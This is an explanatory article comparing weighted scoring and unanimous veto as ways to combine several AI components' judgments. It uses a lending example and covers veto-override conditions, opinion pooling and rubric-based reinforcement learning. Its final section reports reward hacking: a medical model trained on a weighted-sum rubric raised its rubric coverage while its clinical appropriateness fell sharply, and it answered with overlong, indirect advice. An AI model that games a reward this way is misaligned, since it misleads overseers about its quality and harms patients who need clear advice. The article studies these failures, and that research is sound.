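# Weighted scoring and unanimous veto as ways of combining the judgments of several AI components

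## The two rules and how they are compared

Weighted scoring and unanimous veto are two rules for turning the judgments of several AI components into one decision. A component is any model, agent (a model that acts through software tools) or ordinary program that judges a proposal by its own criteria. The proposal may be an action, an output or a design. Weighted scoring adds or averages the components' scores and accepts the proposal if the result reaches a threshold. Unanimous veto accepts the proposal only if no component objects. Because the two rules can reach opposite decisions on the same judgments, *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) uses them as the two extremes of an experiment on coordination.

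### Components and what they return

Designers divide the judging among components because a proposal usually has to meet several standards, and the data and methods for testing one are often of little use for another. Lending is an example. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026), a paper on governance software for agents, describes a hypothetical regional bank where one agent verifies an applicant's documents, another searches sanctions lists and another applies credit policy. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) studies a credit pipeline with separate underwriting, compliance and legal agents. *MASCA* (Jajoo, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) presents a research prototype whose agents examine credit history, income, debt and profitability. Its later stages combine the findings partly by weighted scoring.

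It is less certain that the division improves accuracy. On 200 cases from a German credit dataset, the prototype classified 53.5% of applicants correctly when it ran on OpenAI's o3-mini model, against 45.5% for a single o3-mini agent that did every subtask. The difference is 16 cases, which is only weak evidence for the division, and both figures are too low for a lender to rely on.

Suppose, then, that a lender runs six components, and that a loan application comes back with these results:

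| Component | Question | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default risk | Is the borrower likely to repay? | 0.9 | Accept |
| Profit | Will the loan earn more than it costs? | 0.9 | Accept |
| Fraud | Is the application genuine? | 0.9 | Accept |
| Affordability | Can the borrower meet the payments without hardship? | 0.9 | Accept |
| Fair lending | Is the decision free of unlawful discrimination? | 0.9 | Accept |
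| Sanctions | Is the borrower clear of the sanctions lists? | 0.1 | Object |

Such a system needs at least a score and a verdict from each component. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz also had each component return a set of objections, which could be empty. Every objection had to state a concrete deficiency, with a reference to the proposal that someone else could verify. The verifier in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) returns a detailed certificate containing the checks it ran, the evidence for them and whatever it could not resolve. In one case the certificate held an executable counterexample to a program that the benchmark had rewarded. The lender's component could likewise return the matching entry on the sanctions list along with its score of 0.1, so that staff could compare the entry with the applicant's date of birth.

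A component may also abstain. In *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*, Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026) tested an insurance system that can accept an application, reject it or refer it to a person. The multi-agent version had its largest advantage on applications that lacked information or required several steps of reasoning, where it was better at avoiding automatic decisions without adequate support. In *One Gate Is Not Enough*, Besanson (2026) allows five responses from controls that check an agent's authority, budget and evidence. Admit, substitute (replace a faulty input) and degrade (run a reduced version) let some form of the action go ahead, while escalate and block hold it.

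### The rules in formulas

Let s_i be the score of component i, w_i its weight and τ the threshold. The weights are zero or positive and sum to one. Weighted scoring accepts a proposal if

Σ w_i s_i ≥ τ

With equal weights, the left-hand side is the ordinary mean. For the loan, the mean is (5 × 0.9 + 0.1) / 6 = 4.6 / 6, or about 0.77. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz used equal weights and a threshold of 0.6, so under their settings the lender grants the loan. They call the rule scalar aggregation because it reduces the judgments to a single number.

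Unanimous veto works on the verdicts. If r_i is the verdict of component i, the rule accepts a proposal only if

r_i = accept for every i

Under unanimous veto, the lender refuses the loan because the sanctions component objects, and the other five scores don't affect the decision. Scores can still matter indirectly. If each component objects exactly when its score is below some cut-off c, unanimous veto is the same as requiring the lowest score to be at least c. The lowest score here is 0.1, which is below any plausible cut-off.

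Both rules discard information. Weighted scoring ignores the verdicts, the reasons and the spread of the scores. Six components that all scored the loan at about 0.77 would produce the same total as five at 0.9 and one at 0.1. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) makes the general point about AI evaluation that an aggregate can leave several states indistinguishable even though a later decision depends on the difference. Unanimous veto registers that a component objected but not how strongly, so one mild objection blocks a proposal just as six serious ones would.

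The veto rule can be stated as "every component accepts" or "no component objects", and the two are equivalent when each component must either accept or object. They give different results if the sanctions component cannot reach its list and returns no verdict. The first wording then holds the loan, while the second lets it through without a sanctions check. Weighted scoring also needs a convention for missing scores. Leaving the missing score out of the mean gives the loan 0.9, and counting it as zero gives 0.75, so at a threshold of 0.6 the lender grants the loan either way without having checked the list.

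A veto also has to be enforced. *VReAct* (2026), a design for checking agents' work, requires that a verdict come from a component other than the one that produced the work, and that the controlling program enforce it. If the agent that arranges loans receives the sanctions objection as advice and can proceed anyway, the lender does not have unanimous veto, even if its documentation says it does.

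### Objections that support can and cannot outweigh

An objection is compensable if enough support from other components can outweigh it, and non-compensable if no amount of support can. The sanctions objection is compensable under equal weights and a threshold of 0.6, but non-compensable under unanimous veto. The terms describe how a rule treats an objection, not how serious the objection is or whether it is correct.

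The vocabulary is older than AI agents and comes from work on combining unlike measurements into one index. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) compares two imaginary countries on two indicators that run from 0 to 1. One country scores 0.5 on both, and the other scores 1.0 and 0.0. An arithmetic mean gives them equal scores, because it lets a surplus on one indicator make up for a deficit on the other at a constant rate. In the lending example, with equal weights, a tenth of a point more on profit always makes up for a tenth of a point less on sanctions, however low the sanctions score already is. A mean therefore cannot enforce a lower limit on any one indicator, and da Silva Vieira and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants such a limit must build it into the step that combines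 the scores. Their examples of non-compensatory methods are the minimum and the veto.

Besanson distinguishes satisfying constraints from weighing preferences. When several controls each represent a hard requirement, an action is permissible only if every control permits it, and satisfying one control by a large margin does not make up for failing another. Preferences can be traded against each other. For example, a lender may reasonably accept less profit in return for a safer borrower, and a weighted sum is a natural way to express that exchange. It is much harder to say how much profit would justify lending to someone who matches a sanctions list.

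A system can apply both rules to the same components. *AgentV-RL* (2026) describes two verifiers, one working forward through a solution and the other backward. To choose among several candidate solutions, the system averages the two verifiers' confidence scores for each and picks the candidate with the highest average. To decide whether a solution needs revision, it counts the solution as correct only if both verifiers judge it correct.

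### Throughput and errors

Throughput is the share of proposals that a system accepts without further work. A false acceptance occurs when the system accepts a proposal it should have rejected, and a false rejection occurs when it rejects one it should have accepted. When the two rules give different results for the same case, facts outside the rules determine which result is wrong. If the applicant is the person on the sanctions list, weighted scoring has produced a false acceptance, but if the applicant only shares that person's name, unanimous veto has produced a false rejection.

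A good rule and a bad one can have the same throughput. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 loan applications and should grant 900 and refuse 100. Rule A grants 850 of the sound loans and 30 of the unsound ones. Rule B grants 800 sound loans and 80 unsound ones. Both rules have a throughput of 88%, but rule A grants 30% of the unsound loans and rule B grants 80%. Rule B also refuses 100 sound loans, twice as many as rule A.

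Papers use the word "coverage" for different quantities. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz use it for the number of proposals accepted, which differs from throughput only in being a count. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) uses it for the share of cases that the system decides without a person, whichever way the decision goes. In that study, an agent reviewed a simpler classifier's output on 60 cases. The agent got 39 right, and the classifier got 43 right. The researchers then used the errors they had seen to devise an escalation rule, which would have sent two of the 60 cases to a human reviewer, giving a coverage of 96.7%. Both of those cases were errors, but the system would still have decided 19 of the other 58 wrongly.

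Speed is a separate measure, although engineers often use "throughput" for the number of cases a system handles in a given time. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a working identity-check system for a US consumer credit product. Four agents with different tasks contribute to a result of pass, refer or reject, with reasons. About four in five cases finished automatically on the same day, whereas the earlier process had taken a median of two to three days. Human reviewers finished the rest within a week. These figures show that the system settled most cases quickly, but they do not give the share of applicants it passed, since an automatic rejection is also a settled case, or the share it judged correctly.

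### Redundant and specialised components

Components are redundant if they assess the same thing and specialised if they assess different things. Three fraud models that read the same application are redundant, while a fraud model and an affordability model are specialised. Disagreement means something different in each case. If one fraud model classifies an application as genuine and another classifies it as forged, at least one of them is wrong. But if the profit component scores a loan at 0.9 and the sanctions component scores it at 0.1, both may be right, because a loan can be both profitable and illegal.

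Much of the research on combining AI judgments concerns components that all answer the same question. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies of systems in which models argue over several rounds, and included only systems whose agents discuss the same task. Of the 97 approaches with a formal way of settling the debate, 46.4% used a majority vote, 20.6% required consensus, 10.3% used scoring, 5.2% used weighted votes and 4.1% used averages. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) defines unanimity as agreement by all agents on an answer. For the lender, unanimity instead means that six separate questions have each received a satisfactory answer.

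The boundary is not always clear. Of the debate systems, 53.6% gave their agents distinct personas. One of these, PhishDebate, has separate agents inspect a web page's code, address, text and branding, but they all report on whether the page is a phishing attempt. Personas alone separate components even less. Motger and colleagues cite a study in which distinct personas did not reliably produce different reasoning.

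When components are redundant, how much another vote adds depends on whether its errors are independent of the others'. Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, points out that agents that inherit the same faulty source may all repeat its error, so a wide margin of votes can reflect a single mistake. The weights also have a fairly clear meaning here, since they represent how far to trust each component. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) notes that equal weights let inaccurate verifiers cancel out accurate ones, and fits better weights to examples with known correct answers.

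The lender cannot fit weights for its six components this way without first deciding what a good loan is. The sanctions and profit components assess different things, so the sanctions weight expresses how much sanctions should count against profit, rather than how accurate the sanctions component is. So evidence that averaging improves a panel of redundant verifiers is poor evidence that it suits a panel of specialised ones.

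Designers choose a rule both for running systems and for training. A running system applies the rule to each action before the action takes effect. In training, the components' judgments can instead become a reward, the number that reinforcement learning adjusts a model to increase. Motger and colleagues describe a debate system that turns verifier scores into rewards. A lender that approves the example loan at 0.77 has made one questionable loan, but a training process that uses 0.77 as the reward for such loans will push the model to propose more of them whenever the alternatives score lower.

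## Weighted scoring and when it can outweigh an objection

In weighted scoring, the designer puts the components' scores on a common scale, gives each component a weight, adds the weighted scores and compares the total with a threshold. Each step loses information. The weights and threshold together determine whether support from some components can outweigh an objection from another.

### Putting scores on a common scale

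Adding scores assumes that 0.9 from one component means the same as 0.9 from another. Language models often violate this assumption, even when marking the same work. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models mark 977 Portuguese practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models agreed with human markers about equally well, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient models differed in severity by 219 points. Correlation measures how similarly two markers rank essays, so it doesn't detect that one is harsher throughout. Severity also changed by up to 133 points between versions of a model. If a lender ran all six components on one model and an upgrade lowered every score by 0.13, a loan that used to total 0.70 would total 0.57 and fall below a threshold of 0.6, even though nothing about the applicant had changed.

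Models also use different parts of a scale. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that on a five-point scale, one model may use all five scores while another effectively uses three. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested twelve judge models and found that their scores bunched near the top, with many ties. For a component like that, a score of 0.7 may indicate a serious objection, and a threshold of 0.6 will stop very little.

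Designers can correct part of this by calibrating each model's scores against a set of items that people have already scored. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) uses such a set to align the distribution of a new judge's scores with that of the human scores. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) treats the scores as ordinal, meaning that their order is meaningful but the gaps between them are not, and matches them by percentile. In Sunkavalli's tests, 30 to 100 human-scored essays were enough to remove most of the error that calibration could remove, but the models still disagreed about particular essays.

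These methods need human scores for a quality that all the judges measure, but there is no single quality that all six of the lender's specialised components measure. Calibrating each component against its own past cases would still not show how much extra profit makes up for a given drop in the sanctions score.

### Setting weights and adding

That exchange rate has to come from the weights, but the stated weights can misrepresent it. A component's influence depends on both its weight and how much its scores vary. Suppose sanctions scores nearly always lie between 0.9 and 1.0, while profit scores run from 0.2 to 1.0. With equal weights of 1/6, ordinary differences in profit scores move the total by up to 0.13, while those in sanctions scores move it by less than 0.02. Profit then decides most cases, although the lender's documentation describes the two components as equally important.

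Overlap between components also distorts the weights. Sunkavalli found that when a model returns several sub-scores for an essay in a single call, they all partly reflect one general impression of the essay, an effect known as halo. Asking for each sub-score in a separate call halved the effect. A lender that asks one model for all six scores at once may therefore count one general impression of the applicant six times.

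Adding the scores then hides which component objected. With equal weights, the example loan totals 0.77 whether the score of 0.1 came from the sanctions component or the profit component. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, argues that summed scores are hard to justify in regulated fields because the total doesn't identify the condition that caused a refusal, while a veto records which check failed. Logging the six scores only partly solves this. If all six components give a loan 0.58, the loan misses a threshold of 0.6 and no single component is the cause.

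### The condition for outweighing a veto

Besanson gives an exact condition for when a weighted sum can override a veto. Let every score lie between 0 and 1, and let a score of 0 stand for a veto. Let W be the sum of the weights, none of them negative and not all zero, and let w_min be the smallest. The largest total that a proposal can reach without the component that has the smallest weight is

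L* = W − w_min

For a positive threshold τ, the sum can accept some vetoed proposal if and only if τ ≤ L*.

To prove this, first suppose that τ ≤ L*. If the component with the smallest weight gives a proposal 0 and every other component gives it 1, the total is exactly L*, which reaches the threshold, so the rule accepts a vetoed proposal. Now suppose that τ > L* and some component j gives a proposal 0. The other components can contribute at most W − w_j, which is no more than L* and therefore less than τ, so the rule rejects the proposal.

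For the lender, W is 1 and each weight is 1/6, so L* is 5/6, or about 0.83. The threshold of 0.6 is far below that. Even two zeros may not stop a loan, because four scores of 0.9 and two of 0 give 3.6 / 6, or exactly 0.6. Three zeros always stop it, because the other three components can add at most 0.5.

Raising the threshold to 0.84 protects every veto, but it also rejects some loans that no component objected to, such as one that all six score at 0.8. A single low score guarantees rejection only if it is zero or very close to it. The sanctions component in the example returned 0.1, and if the other five had all returned 1, the total would have been 0.85 and the lender would still have granted the loan. The required threshold also rises with the number of components. With n equal weights it must exceed 1 − 1/n, which is 0.95 for twenty components.

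In an earlier draft, Besanson made a much broader claim, that any score which rises with each component's score and accepts at least one proposal must also accept some vetoed proposal. An independent review refuted this by adding three scores and setting the threshold at 2.5. Three perfect scores total 3 and pass, but a proposal vetoed with a zero can total at most 2. Besanson then replaced the claim with the condition on τ.

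Besanson also enumerated every case in a small system with three controls. Each control returns "admit", "substitute", "degrade", "escalate" or "block", which score 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. A veto rule would hold the action in 98 of the 125 possible combinations, because each of those contains at least one "escalate" or "block". Besanson tried 66 sets of weights with four thresholds each, and the most permissive of these 264 settings accepted 48 of the 98.

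The figure of 48 is higher than ordinary weights would produce. One setting that produces it puts all the weight on a single control, with a threshold of 0.5, and so ignores the other two. It accepts 75 combinations, of which only 27 are free of any hold. With equal weights and a threshold of 0.6, the weighted sum accepts 12 of the 98 combinations that at least one control holds, and refuses 4 of the 27 that no control holds. In 37 of the 98, a control escalates but none blocks, and the theorem doesn't cover these because "escalate" scores 0.25 rather than zero. For the other 61, which contain a true zero, the condition agreed with direct calculation in all 1,064 settings that Besanson checked. These counts don't measure how often such combinations arise in practice.

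Zabolotnii proves the corresponding result for scores that measure risk, where a system refuses an action once the weighted sum reaches the threshold. If each risk signal is either 0 or 1, and each is sometimes 1 while the others are 0, the sum agrees with a veto in every case exactly when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, because any one signal is then enough for a refusal. An introductory example in one vendor's documentation fails this condition, with weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be a request for login credentials adds only 0.38 to the sum and gets through.

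Zabolotnii tried those weights on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposed to write a file. The weighted sum let through 56 of the 63 writes that the system should have blocked. The other seven had each set off two signals. With the weights reassigned and the threshold lowered to 0.05, the sum matched the veto in all 174 cases, including two that both rules wrongly refused. Zabolotnii then had another company's model write 124 new cases without seeing the checks. The veto let through 35 of the 79 faulty actions among them, and the tuned sum let through the same 35. The choice of rule makes no difference when no component notices a fault, though some of these faults were outside what the checks were meant to catch.

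### Whether a very large weight can do the work of a veto

A designer can keep a weighted sum and still give the sanctions component a veto by making its weight large enough. By Besanson's argument applied to one component, a zero from component j always blocks when w_j is greater than 1 − τ. At a threshold of 0.6, a weight of 0.41 is enough. Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, claims that no choice of weights can guarantee a veto unless the designer turns the system into one of explicit hard constraints. That claim is too strong, because Lavi's proof sets the other scores high enough to reach the threshold, which is impossible if the threshold exceeds their combined weight.

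A large weight is a poor substitute for a veto, though. A weight of 0.41 lets a component block with a score of 0 but not with a score of 0.1, since five perfect scores from the others would bring the total to 0.63. To block with any score of s or lower, the component's weight must exceed (1 − τ) / (1 − s), which is about 0.44 for scores up to 0.1 and 0.8 for scores up to 0.5.

A heavy weight also increases the effect of a component's approval. If the sanctions component has a weight of 0.8, a perfect sanctions score brings the total to 0.8, and the lender grants the loan even if the other five components all return zero. The problem is milder at a weight of 0.45, but an applicant who is clear of the sanctions lists still needs an average of only 0.27 on the other five scores. A veto avoids this problem because it lets a component block a loan but not approve one on its own.

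The threshold τ also limits how many components can have a veto at once. Each needs a weight above 1 − τ, and the weights sum to one, so the number of components with a veto must be less than 1 / (1 − τ). At a threshold of 0.6, at most two components can have a veto. For all six to have one, the threshold must exceed 5/6.

*AgentCanary* (2026), a security benchmark for agents, adds weighted scores for whether the agent avoided harm, whether it recognised the risk and whether it completed the user's task, with most of the weight on avoiding harm. If that weight is α, an agent that causes the harm but does everything else perfectly still scores 1 − α. The benchmark sets a weight to zero when its score has no meaning for a task, so how much the other scores can offset a harm varies with the kind of task.

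*GAPS* (2025), a benchmark for medical AI, uses an explicit override instead. It deducts weighted penalties for lesser errors, but a critical error sets the whole score to zero. A penalty at least as large as all the credit available on a question would have the same effect, because the benchmark raises negative scores to zero, but the available credit varies between questions. One advantage of a penalty over a heavy weight is that an answer earns nothing extra for avoiding the error.

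### From the average to the minimum

Designers can also change how the scores combine. The power mean is a family of averages with one adjustable number, p:

M_p = (Σ w_i s_i^p)^(1/p)

At p = 1 it is the ordinary weighted mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores after raising each to the power of its weight. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score, provided that every weight is positive. Lower values of p give low scores more influence. With six equal weights, the results are:

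| Rule | p | Five at 0.9, one at 0.1 | Five at 0.9, one at 0 | All six at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Power mean | 1/2 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 |

Besanson's condition extends to this family. For p above 0 and weights that sum to one, a vetoed proposal can score at most (1 − w_min)^(1/p). For the lender this maximum is 0.83 at p = 1 and 0.69 at p = 1/2, and it drops below 0.6 once p is less than about 0.36. With p that low, the lender can keep its threshold of 0.6, refuse any loan that a component scores at zero, and still grant the loan that all six components score at 0.8. A low p therefore protects vetoes better than a high threshold does. The lender still has to choose how to treat scores just above zero, since the geometric mean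 would grant the example loan and the harmonic mean would refuse it.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a tool that assesses the risks of AI models and lets users choose between average and worst-case scoring. The worst-case setting takes the model's lowest score on each test item, then averages these scores across a group of items, so better results on other items can still outweigh a zero on one. The tool separately combines a model's safety score with an inverse measure of its capability, using a weighted geometric mean. A safety score of zero makes this combined score zero, unless the user has put all the weight on capability.

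### Linear and logarithmic pooling

Opinion pooling combines several components' estimates of the probability of the same event. Suppose the lender has six fraud models that each estimate the probability that an application is genuine. A linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean of these estimates. A logarithmic pool takes the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome, here "genuine" and "forged", and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

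Linear and logarithmic pooling give nearly the same result when opinions are moderate. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, imagine three epidemiologists who put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. The linear pool is 50% and the logarithmic pool about 49%. The two methods differ much more when one of the probabilities is near zero. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of two forecasts, 0.001 and 0.5, whose logarithmic pool is about 0.03. The linear pool would be 0.25.

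In a logarithmic pool, a component that assigns a probability of exactly zero has a veto. Its factor in the product is zero at any positive weight, so the pooled probability is also zero. Allard, Comunian and Renard (2012), in *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience*, call this the 0/1 forcing property, and note that linear pooling lacks it unless one source has all the weight.

This sensitivity is useful when a low probability reflects real knowledge. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a monster is under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither saw it. The logarithmic pool gives a 94.6% probability that the monster is under the third bed, while the linear pool gives 49.98%, as if neither expert had learned from the other.

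The same sensitivity makes the veto fragile. Suppose five fraud models give an application a 0.9 probability of being genuine, and the sixth returns 0 because it misread a scanned document. The linear pool is 0.75 and the logarithmic pool is 0. Allard and colleagues suggest confining probabilities to a range such as 0.001 to 0.999, partly because a 0 from one source and a 1 from another leave the logarithmic pool undefined. With that floor, the logarithmic pool is 0.66, which passes a threshold of 0.6. With a floor of one in a million, it is 0.38, which fails. Whether the sixth model can block an application therefore depends on a technical setting that few people would think to review.

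Some systems use logarithmic pooling even though nobody chose it as a decision rule. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) point out that adding the raw outputs of several neural networks before converting them to probabilities amounts to logarithmic pooling. Apart from rounding, the standard conversion never produces an exact zero, so a strict veto is unlikely in these systems. A veto can easily occur when a program returns 0 for a failed check or a language model writes "0" as its score.

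Researchers disagree about which pooling method is more accurate. Dietrich and List (2014) argue in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that linear pooling is defensible as a fair procedure but not as a way to reflect the evidence, even if more competent people get more weight. In simulations by Allard and colleagues, logarithmic pooling predicted best and linear pooling worst. But *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* notes that linear pooling often beats more sophisticated methods, which tend to fit past data too closely. All of this work concerns redundant components, such as the six fraud models.

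### What scoring does well

The best-known argument for averaging is that it reduces noise. If n components make independent errors of the same typical size, the typical error of their mean is smaller by a factor of √n. For example, if six components' scores are each typically off by 0.12, their mean is typically off by about 0.05. But under unanimous veto, one large error can decide the outcome.

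A panel of language models is worth far fewer independent judges than it contains. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, a panel of any size is worth at most 1/ρ independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which made them worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items. *RoPoLL* (2026) found correlations between judges' scores of 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third, which limit a panel's worth to about 2.0 and 1.4 independent judges. Asking the same model repeatedly improves accuracy even less. Sunkavalli found that it makes the score more stable but does not remove the model's bias.

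Specialised components may make more independent errors because they use different data. But averaging dilutes every unusual score, whether it is right or wrong. The noise argument for weighted scoring is therefore strongest where a lone low score is more likely to be a mistake than a sign of a real problem that the others missed.

Scoring can also rank proposals. If the lender has money for one more loan and two applications have drawn no objections, unanimous veto accepts both without ranking them, while weighted totals of 0.9 and 0.7 favor the first. When one loan is better on both profit and affordability, the ranking doesn't depend on their exact relative weights.

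Finally, scoring takes account of doubts that are too weak to count as objections. Suppose that each component objects only when its score is below 0.5, and that all six score a loan at 0.55. The loan passes under unanimous veto because no component objects, but it fails under weighted scoring with a threshold of 0.6. Allard and colleagues show that when sources hold different information, the correct combined probability can lie outside the range of the individual estimates, so no average can produce it. Six separate grounds for mild doubt may together be a good reason to refuse the loan, but the mean will still be 0.55, which may understate the problem.

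## Training a model against a weighted score

A model trained with a weighted score as its reward can learn to score well on some criteria while ignoring an objection on another. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means gaining reward in a way the model's designers would not endorse. Besanson's threshold condition does not prevent this, because training compares proposals with each other rather than with a threshold.

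### How rubric-based reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning is easiest where a program can check the result, as a compiler does for code. For open-ended tasks such as medical advice, developers often use a rubric, which is a list of separate criteria for each prompt. The model in training writes several answers to the prompt. A second model, the judge, marks each criterion as met or unmet, and a formula turns the verdicts into a reward. The usual formula is a weighted sum:

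R = Σ w_i s_i / Σ w_i

Here s_i is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it does not. Some rubrics also have negative weights for things an answer should avoid. A widely used training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, and makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely.

One judge usually returns all the verdicts, often in a single call. The criteria cover different questions, as the lender's six components do, but the verdicts share that judge's weaknesses. Experiments that change only the formula are good evidence about the formula, but much weaker evidence about a panel of components that different teams built on different data.

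### A medical model that scored higher and answered worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests the weighted sum on medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on prompts that had roughly 30 criteria each, then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. Coverage is the score on detailed, question-specific criteria much like those in the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that practising clinicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. These criteria test whether an answer gets the main decision right for the person asking, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

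Training on the weighted sum raised the smaller model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100 but cut its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. A developer who tracked only coverage would have seen an improvement. The larger model's appropriateness also fell, from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the smaller model's training and saved the model at intervals, well over half of the fall in appropriateness came in the first 50 of 300 steps.

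The full text of one test prompt was "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria, one of which was that an emergency referral must not be too wordy or indirect to act on.

The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro did the scoring. On a separate set of answers labelled by physicians, it agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 in balanced accuracy). It did worse on complex responses (0.45 against 0.57), which is a concern because the trained model writes such long answers. However, two judge models working without a rubric also preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of the pairs where they had a clear preference.

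### Why a sum favours cheap criteria

Let p_i be the probability that the model's answer meets criterion i. Under the weighted sum, the expected reward is Σ w_i p_i / Σ w_i. A small increase in p_i therefore raises the expected reward at the fixed rate w_i / Σ w_i, regardless of how the answer does on the other criteria. A correct decision about whether a patient needs emergency care may carry the same weight as a reminder to drink water. Training then tends to produce the reminder because it is far easier to learn.

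Now suppose that n criteria form a group that earns reward only if the answer meets all of them. If the criteria are independent, the expected reward for the group is proportional to the product

P = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n

A small increase in p_i raises the product P at the rate P / p_i, which is the product of the other probabilities. Improving on one criterion therefore raises P very little while the answer usually fails the rest of its group. Within the group, P rises fastest when the model improves on the criterion it is least likely to meet.

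For example, suppose four criteria have equal weights, and the model makes the right emergency decision 20% of the time and includes each of three reminders 50% of the time. Under the sum, raising any of these rates by ten percentage points adds 0.025 to the expected reward. Under the product, the same increase adds 0.0125 for the emergency decision and only 0.005 for a reminder. If the model never made the right decision, the product would be zero however often it included the reminders.

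Before any training, the researchers checked the incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, while a paraphrase alone changed it by about 1. An answer that dropped its main advice and added a medical term would therefore have scored higher. When the same criteria were grouped, naming an item changed the reward by −0.3. Deleting the recommendation still lowered it by only 0.8, perhaps because many answers were already failing the group that contained the advice.

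### Changing only the formula

To test the formula, the researchers sorted each rubric's criteria into two to five groups, left the wording unchanged and gave credit only for complete groups. Appropriateness after training was 34.9, compared with 26.0 under the weighted sum, which recovers about a third of the loss. Their full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, a condition that voids the group regardless of how good the rest of it is. ProRubric scored 36.8 on appropriateness and 35.0 on coverage. Both scores were better than the weighted sum's, but appropriateness remained well below the untrained model's 54.1.

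| Training of the 4B model | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum plus one criterion on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
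| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

None of the successful variants in the table scores each criterion separately and adds up the results, but this does not show that vetoes work better than sums. When the judge read the whole checklist and gave one overall score from 1 to 10, the result matched ProRubric's without any strict requirement. Partial credit for each group also did about as well as all-or-nothing credit. The researchers therefore do not claim that a strict conjunction is the better operation.

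Factors other than the formula also matter. Adding one criterion to the plain sum, that the answer stay in scope and suit the person asking, worked nearly as well as grouping, partly because the held-out test measures almost the same thing. Fine-tuning the model on selected example answers, without reinforcement learning, gave an appropriateness of 66.3 and about the same coverage as ProRubric, but lowered the model's score on a medical exam by 5.7 points.

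ProRubric also doesn't give any group a veto, because it still adds the groups' scores together. In one of its rubrics, for a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the group on recognising an emergency has 59 of the 233 points. An answer that fails this group can still earn 75% of the reward. Adding material therefore still helps, and ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model.

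### Length, judge, training penalty and weights

Length was the most obvious alternative explanation, since training against the weighted sum made answers about four times as long. Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness only from 26.0 to 27.1.

The choice of judge changed the size of the effect but not its direction. A judge from the same family as the training judge measured an 8.2-point drop in appropriateness, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro measured a 28.1-point drop. A judge from a third family, GPT-5.6-luna, ranked eleven models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro (rank correlation 0.84).

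Developers often add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's behaviour moves away from that of the model before training. With the strongest penalty, the weighted sum kept an appropriateness of 49.3, but coverage was only 28.4, so the model had learned little. With a medium penalty, ProRubric reached an appropriateness of 48.0 and a coverage of 30.5, while the weighted sum reached 27.9 and 27.7. For a developer who wants some gain in coverage without a large loss of judgment, ProRubric with a medium penalty looks more attractive than ProRubric without one.

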